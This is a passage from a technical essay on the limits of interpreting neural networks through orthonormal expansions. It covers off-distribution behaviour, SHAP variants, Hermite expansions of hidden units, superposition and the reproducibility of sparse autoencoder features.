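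The network's weights, by contrast, can be examined without any triggered input. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 study by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues that uses the weights and Hermite expansions to track the distribution of activations from layer to layer. This method can beat random sampling, even for some low-probability events. So far it applies to very wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, so it does not yet cover triggers, which networks acquire in training.

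## Inputs the data distribution never produces

A network's behavior on a trigger with probability one in a million affects its coefficients very slightly, and its behavior on an input with probability zero does not affect them at all. Suppose two networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every input in the support of μ, the set of inputs to which μ gives weight. Then $f\varphi_i$ and $g\varphi_i$ have the same average under μ for every basis function $\varphi_i$, so the networks have identical coefficients, however much they differ on other inputs.

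The converse follows from Parseval's identity. If $c_i$ and $d_i$ are the coefficients of $f$ and $g$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-g)^2]=\sum_i(c_i-d_i)^2.$$

If all the coefficients match, the left side is 0 and the networks agree with probability 1 under μ. A complete spectrum therefore determines a network's behaviour on the support of μ but does not constrain it anywhere else.

### Two networks with the same spectrum

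Suppose a loan form has three boxes, for employed, unemployed and retired, and each applicant ticks exactly one. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 for a ticked box and 0 for an empty one. One network outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $1-x_2-x_3$. They agree on all three valid forms but disagree on all five invalid ones. On (1, 1, 0), for example, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

Here, the identity between one-hot bits that earlier made a single network's decomposition ambiguous also hides a real difference between two networks. An orthonormal basis for the three valid forms has only three functions, so its three coefficients can't determine a network's outputs on all eight patterns of ticks. Switching to accuracy, $R^2$ or KL divergence would not help, because they use only the outputs on those three forms.

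Ordinary training can produce such networks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

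All the transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings like ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule. One group of networks classified nearly all of these strings as true, and another classified most of them as false. A third, smaller group classified strings by the first bracket alone, although doing so would have misclassified half the false strings in the training data.

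Two networks that are each right on 99% of the original strings must agree on at least 98% of them. If outputs are coded as ±1, the squared differences between the networks' coefficients add up to at most 0.08, but the networks could still disagree on every new string.

### Extrapolating a truncated formula

A spectrum gives no information about how the network behaves on inputs outside the support of the data distribution. A formula built from the spectrum still gives a definite value for any input, so an analyst who uses it far from the data is making a claim about the network that can be badly wrong.

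The rectified linear unit shows how this happens. Under a standard Gaussian, its Hermite expansion up to degree two is

$$0.1995+0.5x+0.1995x^2,$$

which explains 97.7% of the energy. For $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5, where nearly 99% of the inputs lie, the error is never more than 0.2. At $x=-6$, however, the formula gives about 4.4, and the unit itself gives 0. (Strictly speaking, −6 is in the support, because a Gaussian gives some weight to every interval. But values below −6 have a probability of about one in a billion, so a dataset would almost never contain one.)

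Adding terms improves the average and makes the extrapolation worse:

| Highest degree kept | Energy explained | Value at −1 | Value at −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | −0.10 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 99.1% | −0.07 | −13.6 |
| 6 | 99.5% | −0.04 | 34.3 |

The correct value is 0 in both of the last two columns. High powers of $x$ grow very quickly outside the range of the data, but this barely affects the coefficients because inputs there have almost no weight.

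### How much the error can grow

The factor of 25 for the two biased bits came from a general bound, which has a short proof. Let ν be the new distribution, let $e(x)$ be the error of the formula at $x$, and let $R$ be the largest value of $\nu(x)/\mu(x)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^2]=\sum_x\mu(x)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\,e(x)^2\;\le\;R\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2].$$

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral and the ratio becomes the density ratio $d\nu/d\mu$.

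The bound works well when the new population is part of the old one. If an analyst restricts the data to a group that makes up 10% of it, no input becomes more than ten times as likely. So if the mean-square error is 0.01 over all the data, it is at most 0.1 over that group.

If ν gives any weight to an input that has none under μ, $R$ is infinite and the bound is useless. A single blank loan form in a million is enough. $R$ can also be infinite after a harmless change. Shifting a standard Gaussian by $a$ gives a density ratio of $e^{ax-a^2/2}$, which has no maximum even if $a$ is only 0.1. In that case the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a better bound:

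$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^2]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(d\nu/d\mu)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^4]}.$$

For a Gaussian shifted by $a$, the first factor is $e^{a^2/2}$, which is 1.005 for a shift of 0.1 and about 90 for a shift of 3. Moving the inputs to a mean of −3 raises the quadratic formula's mean-square error from 0.011 to 1.05, within the bound of 3.9. The unit almost always outputs 0 at that mean, so always guessing 0 would give an error about 5,000 times smaller than the formula's.

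### Simplified transformers on new inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that measured this kind of failure inside transformers. The experiment used two-layer models trained on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The second layer does this by attention, comparing a vector for the current position (a query) with one for each earlier position (a key).

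Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to simplify the keys and queries in two ways. One method, dimensionality reduction, kept only the few orthogonal directions that account for the most variation, much as an analyst keeps the largest coefficients. The other grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.

The simplified model with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. On deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight directions did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Anyone who relied on these simplified models would have underestimated how well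 the originals generalise.

A third simplification used no data and gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so an analyst relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code, then simplified the keys and queries of one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function, where simplifying one head lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next.

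The unseen bracket patterns could have occurred under the training distribution but happened to be missing from the sample, so a simplification can fail even on inputs within the distribution's support. The models were small, though, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that computing the directions and clusters from more varied data might reduce some of the gaps.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) found a similar gap in the early language model GPT-2 small. The paper studied a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is supposed to reproduce its behaviour on one task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier researchers had concluded that the circuit discards the repeated name and outputs the other one. Nainani and colleagues added a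 sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, which should make this procedure fail, and then another that mentioned her a third time.

The ratio of the circuit's preference for the right name to the full model's would be 1 if they matched perfectly. It was 0.895 on the original prompts, 1.285 with two mentions of the right name, and 2.586 with three. The circuit outperformed the model on prompts with repeated mentions because isolating it cut its other connections, which left some components receiving information about only the wrong name, which they then suppressed.

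The circuit's structure held up much better. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original components and 92% and 85% overlap in the connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) qualifies this result by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt and showing that, for the same task, the circuits cluster by prompt format.

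Sparse autoencoders also have trouble with new combinations of familiar concepts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained them on artificial data in which some concepts never occurred together. When these combinations appeared later, the autoencoders failed to recover the concepts correctly. A standard algorithm given the correct dictionary of directions recovered them almost perfectly at every size tested, so the new combinations could be interpreted. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the directions the autoencoders had learned.

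A failure on new inputs may also have nothing to do with their novelty. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the circuit for the name task on prompts from the task's own distribution. The circuit's worst failures often involved a kiss or a necklace, both on the standard list of objects to give.

### True to the data or true to the model

Testing a network on inputs outside the support can reveal differences that the data hide, but *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues against a popular way of doing so. The method shuffles a feature's values among the examples and measures the feature's importance by how much the model's accuracy falls. If the features include gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant.

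Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, the first five with equal weights. They measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, this method ranked the features correctly in linear models, but in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks it made those two look more important than the other three with the same weight. The forests and networks had no data near many of the shuffled inputs, so their predictions there depended on how they happened to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing each feature's new values from its distribution given the other features, or retraining the model without the feature.

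*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reran this test. In random forests, shuffling inflated the importance of correlated features again, but in linear models and neural networks, their scores stayed close to those of independent features.

This criticism is convincing if the aim is to learn which features matter in the data. But a random forest's strange response to a shuffled input is a real property of the forest, and someone studying the forest may want to know about it.

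The same disagreement has produced two versions of SHAP. To find the average output when only some features are known, the observational version draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. The interventional version ignores that relationship and draws them independently of the known ones, which can create impossible inputs. For the two loan networks, with all three boxes equally common and an applicant who ticked "employed", the scores are:

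| Version and network | Employed | Unemployed | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| observational, either network | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| interventional, $x_1$ | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| interventional, $1-x_2-x_3$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Only the interventional scores distinguish the networks, and they can do so only because they use forms that no applicant could submit.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. In a test on loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set the top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, since observational scores give credit to features that the model does not use. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational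 ranking found more of the right genes, because it spread credit among correlated genes when the model used only some of them.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational one for managing risk. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both have serious difficulties, because the observational version requires a model of how the features are related and the interventional version relies on unfamiliar inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the two by splitting each score into parts.

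Chen and colleagues' answer seems right, and it also applies to orthonormal expansions. Coefficients under the data distribution are true to the data, so they don't distinguish the two loan networks. Coefficients under fair coin flips do, but the coin flips put five eighths of their probability on invalid forms. The masking distribution involves a similar tradeoff, since it gives a language model texts full of gaps. An auditor who wants to know what the network computes should accept this drawback, but someone predicting its decisions on valid forms has no reason to.

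### Do impossible inputs need an explanation?

When something prevents an input from ever reaching a network, there is good reason to ignore what the network would do with it. For example, if the bank's software rejects every form without exactly one tick, the two loan networks will always make the same decisions, and the bank can use either.

The reply fails if conditions change. Suppose the bank adds a fourth box for students but still passes only the original three bits to the network. Every student's input is then (0, 0, 0). The first network rejects all students and the second approves them all, and nobody could have predicted this difference by analyzing the old data.

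It also fails on inputs that people construct deliberately. Anyone who can send data directly to the second network can get a loan by leaving all three boxes empty.

A cautious bank could detect unfamiliar inputs and refuse to process them. Checking that a form has exactly one tick is easy, but no simple rule separates possible photographs from impossible ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats detection as classifying whether an input comes from the training distribution. The network's activations may help. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a toy version of GPT-2 was trained only on stories without typos. When every word in the input contained a typo, nearly 30% more autoencoder features became active on average in one layer. Such a signal could warn an operator, but it would not show what the network is about to do.

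A network's internals can sometimes also be used to predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues found that some attention heads in their bracket networks marked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But the heads were not always the cause. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, networks with one type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely. The same change reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). Removing a component and testing the network on familiar data may therefore reveal little about what the component does on other data.

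Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, obtained more encouraging results with causal methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict whether the model would answer correctly after they changed its prompts, for example by adding typos or translating them. Their best method copied the model's internal value for a known step of the task into other prompts and checked whether the output changed as it should. It gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 tests. For name prompts in another language, it scored 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while predictions based on the model's confidence scored 0.767. The method requires researchers to already know which steps the model uses, and its advantage was much smaller on a broad multiple-choice exam, where they know little about those steps.

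## Learned feature directions spread over many coefficients

Most hidden units in a network take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a fixed curve, such as the rectified linear unit. Such a unit computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where the weights $w$ define a direction in the input space and $\sigma$ is the curve. In the standard Hermite basis, one such unit can spread over millions of coefficients, and no single basis function corresponds to it. The fourth premise, that the basis functions correspond to what the network computes, can therefore fail for a network with only one unit.

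### The Hermite expansion of one unit

Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and $w$ has length 1. Then $w\cdot x$ is also a standard Gaussian, and the curve has a one-variable expansion $\sigma(z)=\sum_k a_kh_k(z)$. We still need to write $h_k(w\cdot x)$ in terms of the Hermite products $h_\alpha(x)=h_{\alpha_1}(x_1)h_{\alpha_2}(x_2)\cdots$, where $|\alpha|$ is the total degree.

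The derivation uses an identity that holds for every number $t$:

$$e^{tz-t^2/2}=\sum_k\frac{t^k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,h_k(z).$$

Put $z=w\cdot x$. Because the squared weights add up to 1, the left side splits into one factor for each input:

$$e^{t\,w\cdot x-t^2/2}=\prod_i e^{(tw_i)x_i-(tw_i)^2/2}.$$

Expanding each factor with the same identity and collecting the terms in $t^k$ gives

$$h_k(w\cdot x)=\sum_{|\alpha|=k}\sqrt{\frac{k!}{\alpha!}}\;w^\alpha\,h_\alpha(x),$$

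where $\alpha!=\alpha_1!\,\alpha_2!\cdots$ and $w^\alpha=w_1^{\alpha_1}w_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots$. The squares of these coefficients add up to $(\sum_iw_i^2)^k=1$, as they should.

Now take 100 inputs with equal weights of 0.1. In the degree-two part, each of the 4,950 pairs of different inputs has a coefficient of $\sqrt2\times0.01$, or about 0.0141, and each of the 100 single-input terms has a coefficient of 0.01. Multiplying by $a_k$ gives the coefficients of the whole unit, here a rectified linear unit:

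| Degree | Number of coefficients | Largest in $h_k(w\cdot x)$ | Largest in the unit | Share of the unit's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 5,050 | 0.0141 | 0.0040 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 171,700 | 0.0024 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 4,421,275 | 0.0005 | 0.00004 | 1.9% |

(Most other curves do have a degree-three part.)

Every input to the unit interacts with every other, because the sum of all of them determines whether the unit is on or off. An analyst who keeps every coefficient above 0.01 keeps only the 100 linear terms, and so would describe the unit as adding up its inputs without any interaction among them.

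### Rotating the basis

The problem disappears if the axes are 100 mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the first of which is $w$. Let $z_i$ be the projection of the input onto the $i$-th vector. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the $z_i$ are again independent standard Gaussians, and the Hermite products in $z$ form an orthonormal basis under the same distribution. In this basis the unit is $\sigma(z_1)$, with one coefficient $a_k$ for each degree $k$. Two coefficients account for 96.7% of the variance, as they do with a single input.

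Engineers who study how uncertain inputs affect a physical model use the same technique. *Enhancing Sparsity of Hermite Polynomial Expansions by Iterative Rotations* (2015) describes one version, and *Projection pursuit adaptation on polynomial chaos expansions* (2022) explains how to convert coefficients between the original and the rotated inputs. *On Learning Gaussian Multi-index Models with Gradient Flow* (2023) proves that the conversion mixes only coefficients of the same total degree. The last column of the table is therefore the same for every rotation, so the share of variance at each degree is safer to report than any individual coefficient.

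The analyst can recover $w$ from the original coefficients without knowing it in advance. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) writes the degree-$k$ coefficients as an array with $k$ indices, equal to a number times the $k$-fold product of $w$ with itself. The 100 linear coefficients are $a_1w$. The 5,050 quadratic coefficients, suitably scaled, fill a symmetric matrix proportional to $ww^\top$, whose only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is $w$. Together, all these coefficients contain no more information about the direction than 100 numbers do.

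*Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) reviews estimators based on this structure. The simplest averages the output times the input vector. For the unit above, 10,000 samples give an estimate whose squared error is about 2% of its squared length. This estimator fails if the curve has no linear part, as with $z^2$, but the matrix of quadratic coefficients still gives the direction. For $z^3-3z$ both fail, and the degree-three coefficients are needed. The direction can thus be recovered by analyzing the coefficients of a given degree together, but not by reading only the largest ones.

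Rotation is useful only in a narrow range of cases, however, because only a Gaussian keeps its coordinates independent under every rotation. The majority vote of 101 bits is also a unit with equal weights, but rotated bits depend on one another, so the product construction no longer gives an orthonormal basis. The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz also rotates the inputs, but it takes its axes from the covariance of the data, and those axes need not include any direction that the network uses.

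### Two directions at an angle

Suppose the network has two units, with directions $w$ and $v$ at an angle of 60°, so that $w\cdot v=0.5$. A rotation preserves angles, and the axes of a basis are 90° apart, so no rotation can make both directions into axes. If we make $w$ the first axis and choose the second so that $v$ lies in the plane of the two, the degree-two part of the second unit becomes

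$$h_2(v\cdot x)=0.25\,h_2(z_1)+0.61\,h_1(z_1)h_1(z_2)+0.75\,h_2(z_2).$$

Adding a second unit, $h_2(w\cdot x)=h_2(z_1)$, makes the coefficient of $h_2(z_1)$ 1.25, which combines contributions from both units. Each unit has energy 1, but their sum has energy 2.5 rather than 2, because their inner product is 0.25. In general, the inner product of $h_k(w\cdot x)$ and $h_k(v\cdot x)$ is $(w\cdot v)^k$, which shrinks quickly with $k$ unless the directions are close.

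A search for the sparsest rotation makes things worse here. Let $p$ and $q$ be the projections onto the directions of $w+v$ and $w-v$, which are perpendicular. Then

$$h_2(w\cdot x)+h_2(v\cdot x)=1.5\,h_2(p)+0.5\,h_2(q).$$

This is exact and has only two coefficients, but neither unit has the direction of $p$ or $q$. An analyst who looked in the network for a unit corresponding to the large coefficient would not find one.

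### How networks find directions

Learning theorists study such functions as single-index models, which depend on the input only through one projection, and multi-index models, which depend on it through a few. A multi-index model has the form $f(x)=g(Lx)$, where the matrix $L$ has few rows, and the span of those rows is called the index space.

Bruna and Hsu explain why some directions are harder to learn than others. Suppose a network already has the right curve but the wrong direction, and let $m$ be the inner product of its direction with the right one. The correlation between the network and the target is then

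$$\sum_k a_k^2\,m^k.$$

With 100 inputs, a random direction typically has $m$ of about 0.1, positive or negative. If the target has a linear term, the correlation starts at about a tenth of that term's energy. If the lowest non-constant term has degree three, the correlation starts at about a thousandth of that term's energy, so the signal for early training is very weak. Cornacchia and colleagues describe this start as the main difficulty. Once the network's direction has moved noticeably toward the target, the rest of training is quick.

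Using each example more than once also helps. According to Cornacchia and colleagues, earlier work showed that training with repeated passes over the data can learn any polynomial of one projection from about $d\log d$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends this result to generic targets that depend on several projections, with a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than $d$. Specially constructed targets can be harder.

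These results support the idea that networks learn directions rather than individual Hermite terms, but they assume a target that depends on a few projections of Gaussian inputs. When there are several projections, the data determine only the index space, because rotating the rows of $L$ within that space and adjusting $g$ to compensate leaves $f$ unchanged. Bruna and Hsu therefore treat recovering the space as the goal. This makes sense in the example with $p$ and $q$, where both pairs of directions span the same plane.

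An analyst can also find the index space of a trained network without an orthonormal basis. The gradient of $f(x) = g(Lx)$ lies in the index space, so the analyst can average $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ over inputs and take the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. The inputs need not be Gaussian or independent. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that, for kernel regression, this average recovers the space from data. If a network has 100 inputs and a five-dimensional index space, a basis adapted to that space needs at most 15 quadratic coefficients instead of 5,050. If the network has 100 independent directions, the index space is the whole input space, and the adapted basis can again need all 5,050.

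### More features than dimensions

The inputs to a unit deep inside a network are the activations of an earlier layer. Many researchers think such a layer represents far more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the features must overlap, and no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

Superposition is different from a rotated code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both features, but rotating the axes back separates them completely. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is therefore not proof of superposition.

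Five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions have inner products of 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting the activation onto its two neighbours gives 0.31 each, even though those features are absent. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes this interference using the Gram matrix of the directions, whose off-diagonal entries are zero only when the features can be read independently. A network can tolerate some interference if few features are active at once, because a threshold removes small false readings.

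Superposition also creates the reverse problem, with more directions than coefficients. One direction among 100 inputs spreads over 5,050 quadratic coefficients, but five directions in a plane share only three, so their five separate strengths can't be determined from those three.

How far this applies to language models is less certain. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites small artificial networks as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations. For larger models, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that a model must use superposition if it represents more concepts as directions than it has dimensions. Ordinary layer sizes make overlap hard to avoid anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons that read from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

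### Whether trained networks favour particular axes

If trained networks aligned their features with individual neurons, an analyst could use the neuron axes without searching for a rotation. The evidence for this alignment varies between parts of the network.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, examined the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. They randomly rotated the axes of each of 12 models, which leaves distances between activations unchanged. Before and after the rotation, they matched each unit of a second system to the axis that correlated with it best, then measured that correlation on new sentences. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotating them would not affect these correlations.

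The difference was small. When the second system was another language model, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 pairs. It also fell for human brain recordings (from 0.071 to 0.052 in one of two experiments) and for linguistic features such as grammatical agreement. Nearly all of the effect developed during training, because models with random initial weights showed a gap of only 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero.

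De Varda and colleagues then searched for the best rotation instead of a random one. It beat the original axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. A single rotation worked about as well for all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. This is encouraging for anyone who wants one good orthonormal basis, but a space with several hundred dimensions has ample room for 16 tasks, so the result is weak evidence about a model with many thousands of features.

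Learned features are more likely to align with individual neurons between the two linear steps of a layer, because the network applies its activation function to each of those neurons separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this explanation by changing the activation function so that it singled out a different set of directions. The activations then clustered around the new directions rather than around the individual neurons.

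In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how few components Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between singular and plural verbs when every other component of the same type is replaced with its average activation. The necessary set was about 100 times smaller when they used neurons instead of the layer's outputs, which are one matrix multiplication later. With a better method for ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, as few as with sparse autoencoder features.

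This is the strongest evidence that a network can be described well in terms of its own units. The sentences came from four simple templates, though, so we don't yet know how many neurons a less regular task would need. The Hermite basis also still has the same problem, because each neuron is a function of a direction in the layer's input, and expanding that function in products of the layer's coordinates would spread it over many coefficients.

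Principal components are another natural set of axes because they are perpendicular and easy to compute. Delisle and Tan found a dominant first component in language models, and it results from training. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, it accounted for about 93% of the variance, compared with at most about 5% in untrained copies. However, it reflects a few extreme activations rather than a collection of features.

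*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, argues that principal components fit features badly because variance misses much of what matters and because features may overlap, while principal components must be orthogonal. In a benchmark it cites, principal components did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at both detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. They did better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model stores something, but generally did worse than simple methods that use labelled examples.

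### Orthonormal bases that adapt

Since the standard bases fit so poorly, one could learn an orthonormal basis that suits the problem. Kamkari, Nabizadeh and Solomon (2026), in *Learning Orthonormal Bases for Function Spaces*, show how to do this for functions, where the basis is infinite. They start from a Fourier basis and rotate it gradually according to

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=K(t)\,Q,\qquad Q(0)=I,$$

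where $Q$ is the rotation so far and $K$ describes the current turn. If reversing the two arguments of $K$ changes its sign, the turn preserves all inner products, so the basis remains orthonormal throughout. Two small neural networks $a$ and $b$ are enough to build such a $K$:

$$K(x,y)=a(x)\,b(y)-b(x)\,a(y).$$

At any moment this turns the functions within a single plane. Kamkari and colleagues prove that a sequence of such turns can come arbitrarily close to any rotation in a very large class. The proof reduces the problem to a finite number of dimensions, where every rotation is a sequence of turns, each within a single plane.

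The user chooses what the basis should be good for. Kamkari and colleagues turned a Fourier basis into the principal components of a set of face photographs, the eigenfunctions of a network's kernel, and patterns of fluid motion. Parseval's identity still holds, so the squared coefficients sum to the function's total energy, and the coefficients are unique once training has fixed the basis.

What the analyst gives up is a fixed meaning for the basis functions. Everyone knows what $x_1x_2$ is, but a learned function is the outcome of a long series of turns by two neural networks, and someone has to interpret it. Sparsity also stops being evidence. Take any network $f$ with mean $c_0$ and standard deviation $s$, and choose

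$$\varphi_1=\frac{f-c_0}{s}$$

as the first non-constant basis function. It has mean 0 and mean square 1, and Gram–Schmidt can supply the rest of the basis. The network then has a single non-constant coefficient that holds all of its variance, and the analyst has learned nothing. A learned basis is informative only if something other than the network's own sparsity determines it, such as the data, a kernel, or a requirement that one basis work for many networks.

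### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary need not be perpendicular, so each feature can in principle have its own direction, which suits superposition. But as with correlated inputs, energies no longer add. If two neighbouring directions from the circle of five are each active with strength 1, their sum has squared length 2.62 instead of 2, and the extra 0.62 can't be assigned to either direction alone. The expansion is also not unique, and the one the analyst gets depends partly on the training run.

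Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

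The differences remained with more runs. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear explanations, so a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

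In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features reappeared across runs more often than Paulo and Belrose had found. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another run 75% of the time on average. Their criterion compares only one set of weights and their dictionaries are smaller, which probably explains part of the difference. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable group to about 8%, where it levelled off.

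The unstable features also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random features of each kind, taking four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The number of unstable features also depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. An older design that penalises the total activation had almost none, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the standard design at a similar level of sparsity.

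Although the unstable features differ between runs, the spaces they span are much the same. To test whether an ambiguous choice of directions could cause this, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 features almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs divided the plane differently. Like the multi-index results, this suggests reporting the space that a group of features spans when the individual directions are not reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

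Reproducibility is a useful test because plausible explanations are easy to find. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since principal components are also reproducible and often miss the features people care about.

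Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the most reproducible features from several runs into a new dictionary and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable features. But building this dictionary requires training several autoencoders, and its directions still overlap.

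## Different mechanisms with the same coefficients

Even an exact, sparse expansion under the right distribution can fail to show how a network computes its output. Coefficients depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same coefficients. A single hidden unit can contribute to millions of coefficients, and several different computations can produce the same coefficient.

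### Three ways to compute the parity of four bits

Suppose a network outputs $f=x_1x_2x_3x_4$, where the inputs are fair ±1 bits. Its only non-zero coefficient is 1, on the parity of all four bits. At least three networks fit this description:

| Network | First internal value | Second internal value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| pairs | $x_1x_2$ | $x_3x_4$ | product of the two values |
| chain | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2x_3$ | second value times $x_4$ |
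| counting | $s=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4$ | $\lvert s\rvert$ | $\big\lvert\lvert s\rvert-2\big\rvert-1$ |

The counting network computes its output from a sum $s$, without multiplying anything. When the number of −1s is even, $s$ is 0 or ±4 and the output is 1, and when the number is odd, $s$ is ±2 and the output is −1.

In the expansion of $f$, the coefficients of $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ are all 0. Two of the three networks still form the product $x_1x_2$, so its zero coefficient doesn't show that a network never forms it.

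The analyst can learn more by expanding the internal values, which are also functions of the input. The internal values of the pairs and chain networks have one coefficient each, on different parities. In the counting network, the second value is

$$|s|=\tfrac32+\tfrac12\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

We can distinguish the three networks by these internal spectra. However, the spectra only show that a value is present, and a network can compute a value that has no effect on its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends similar caution about many studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that catalogued the information present in activations.

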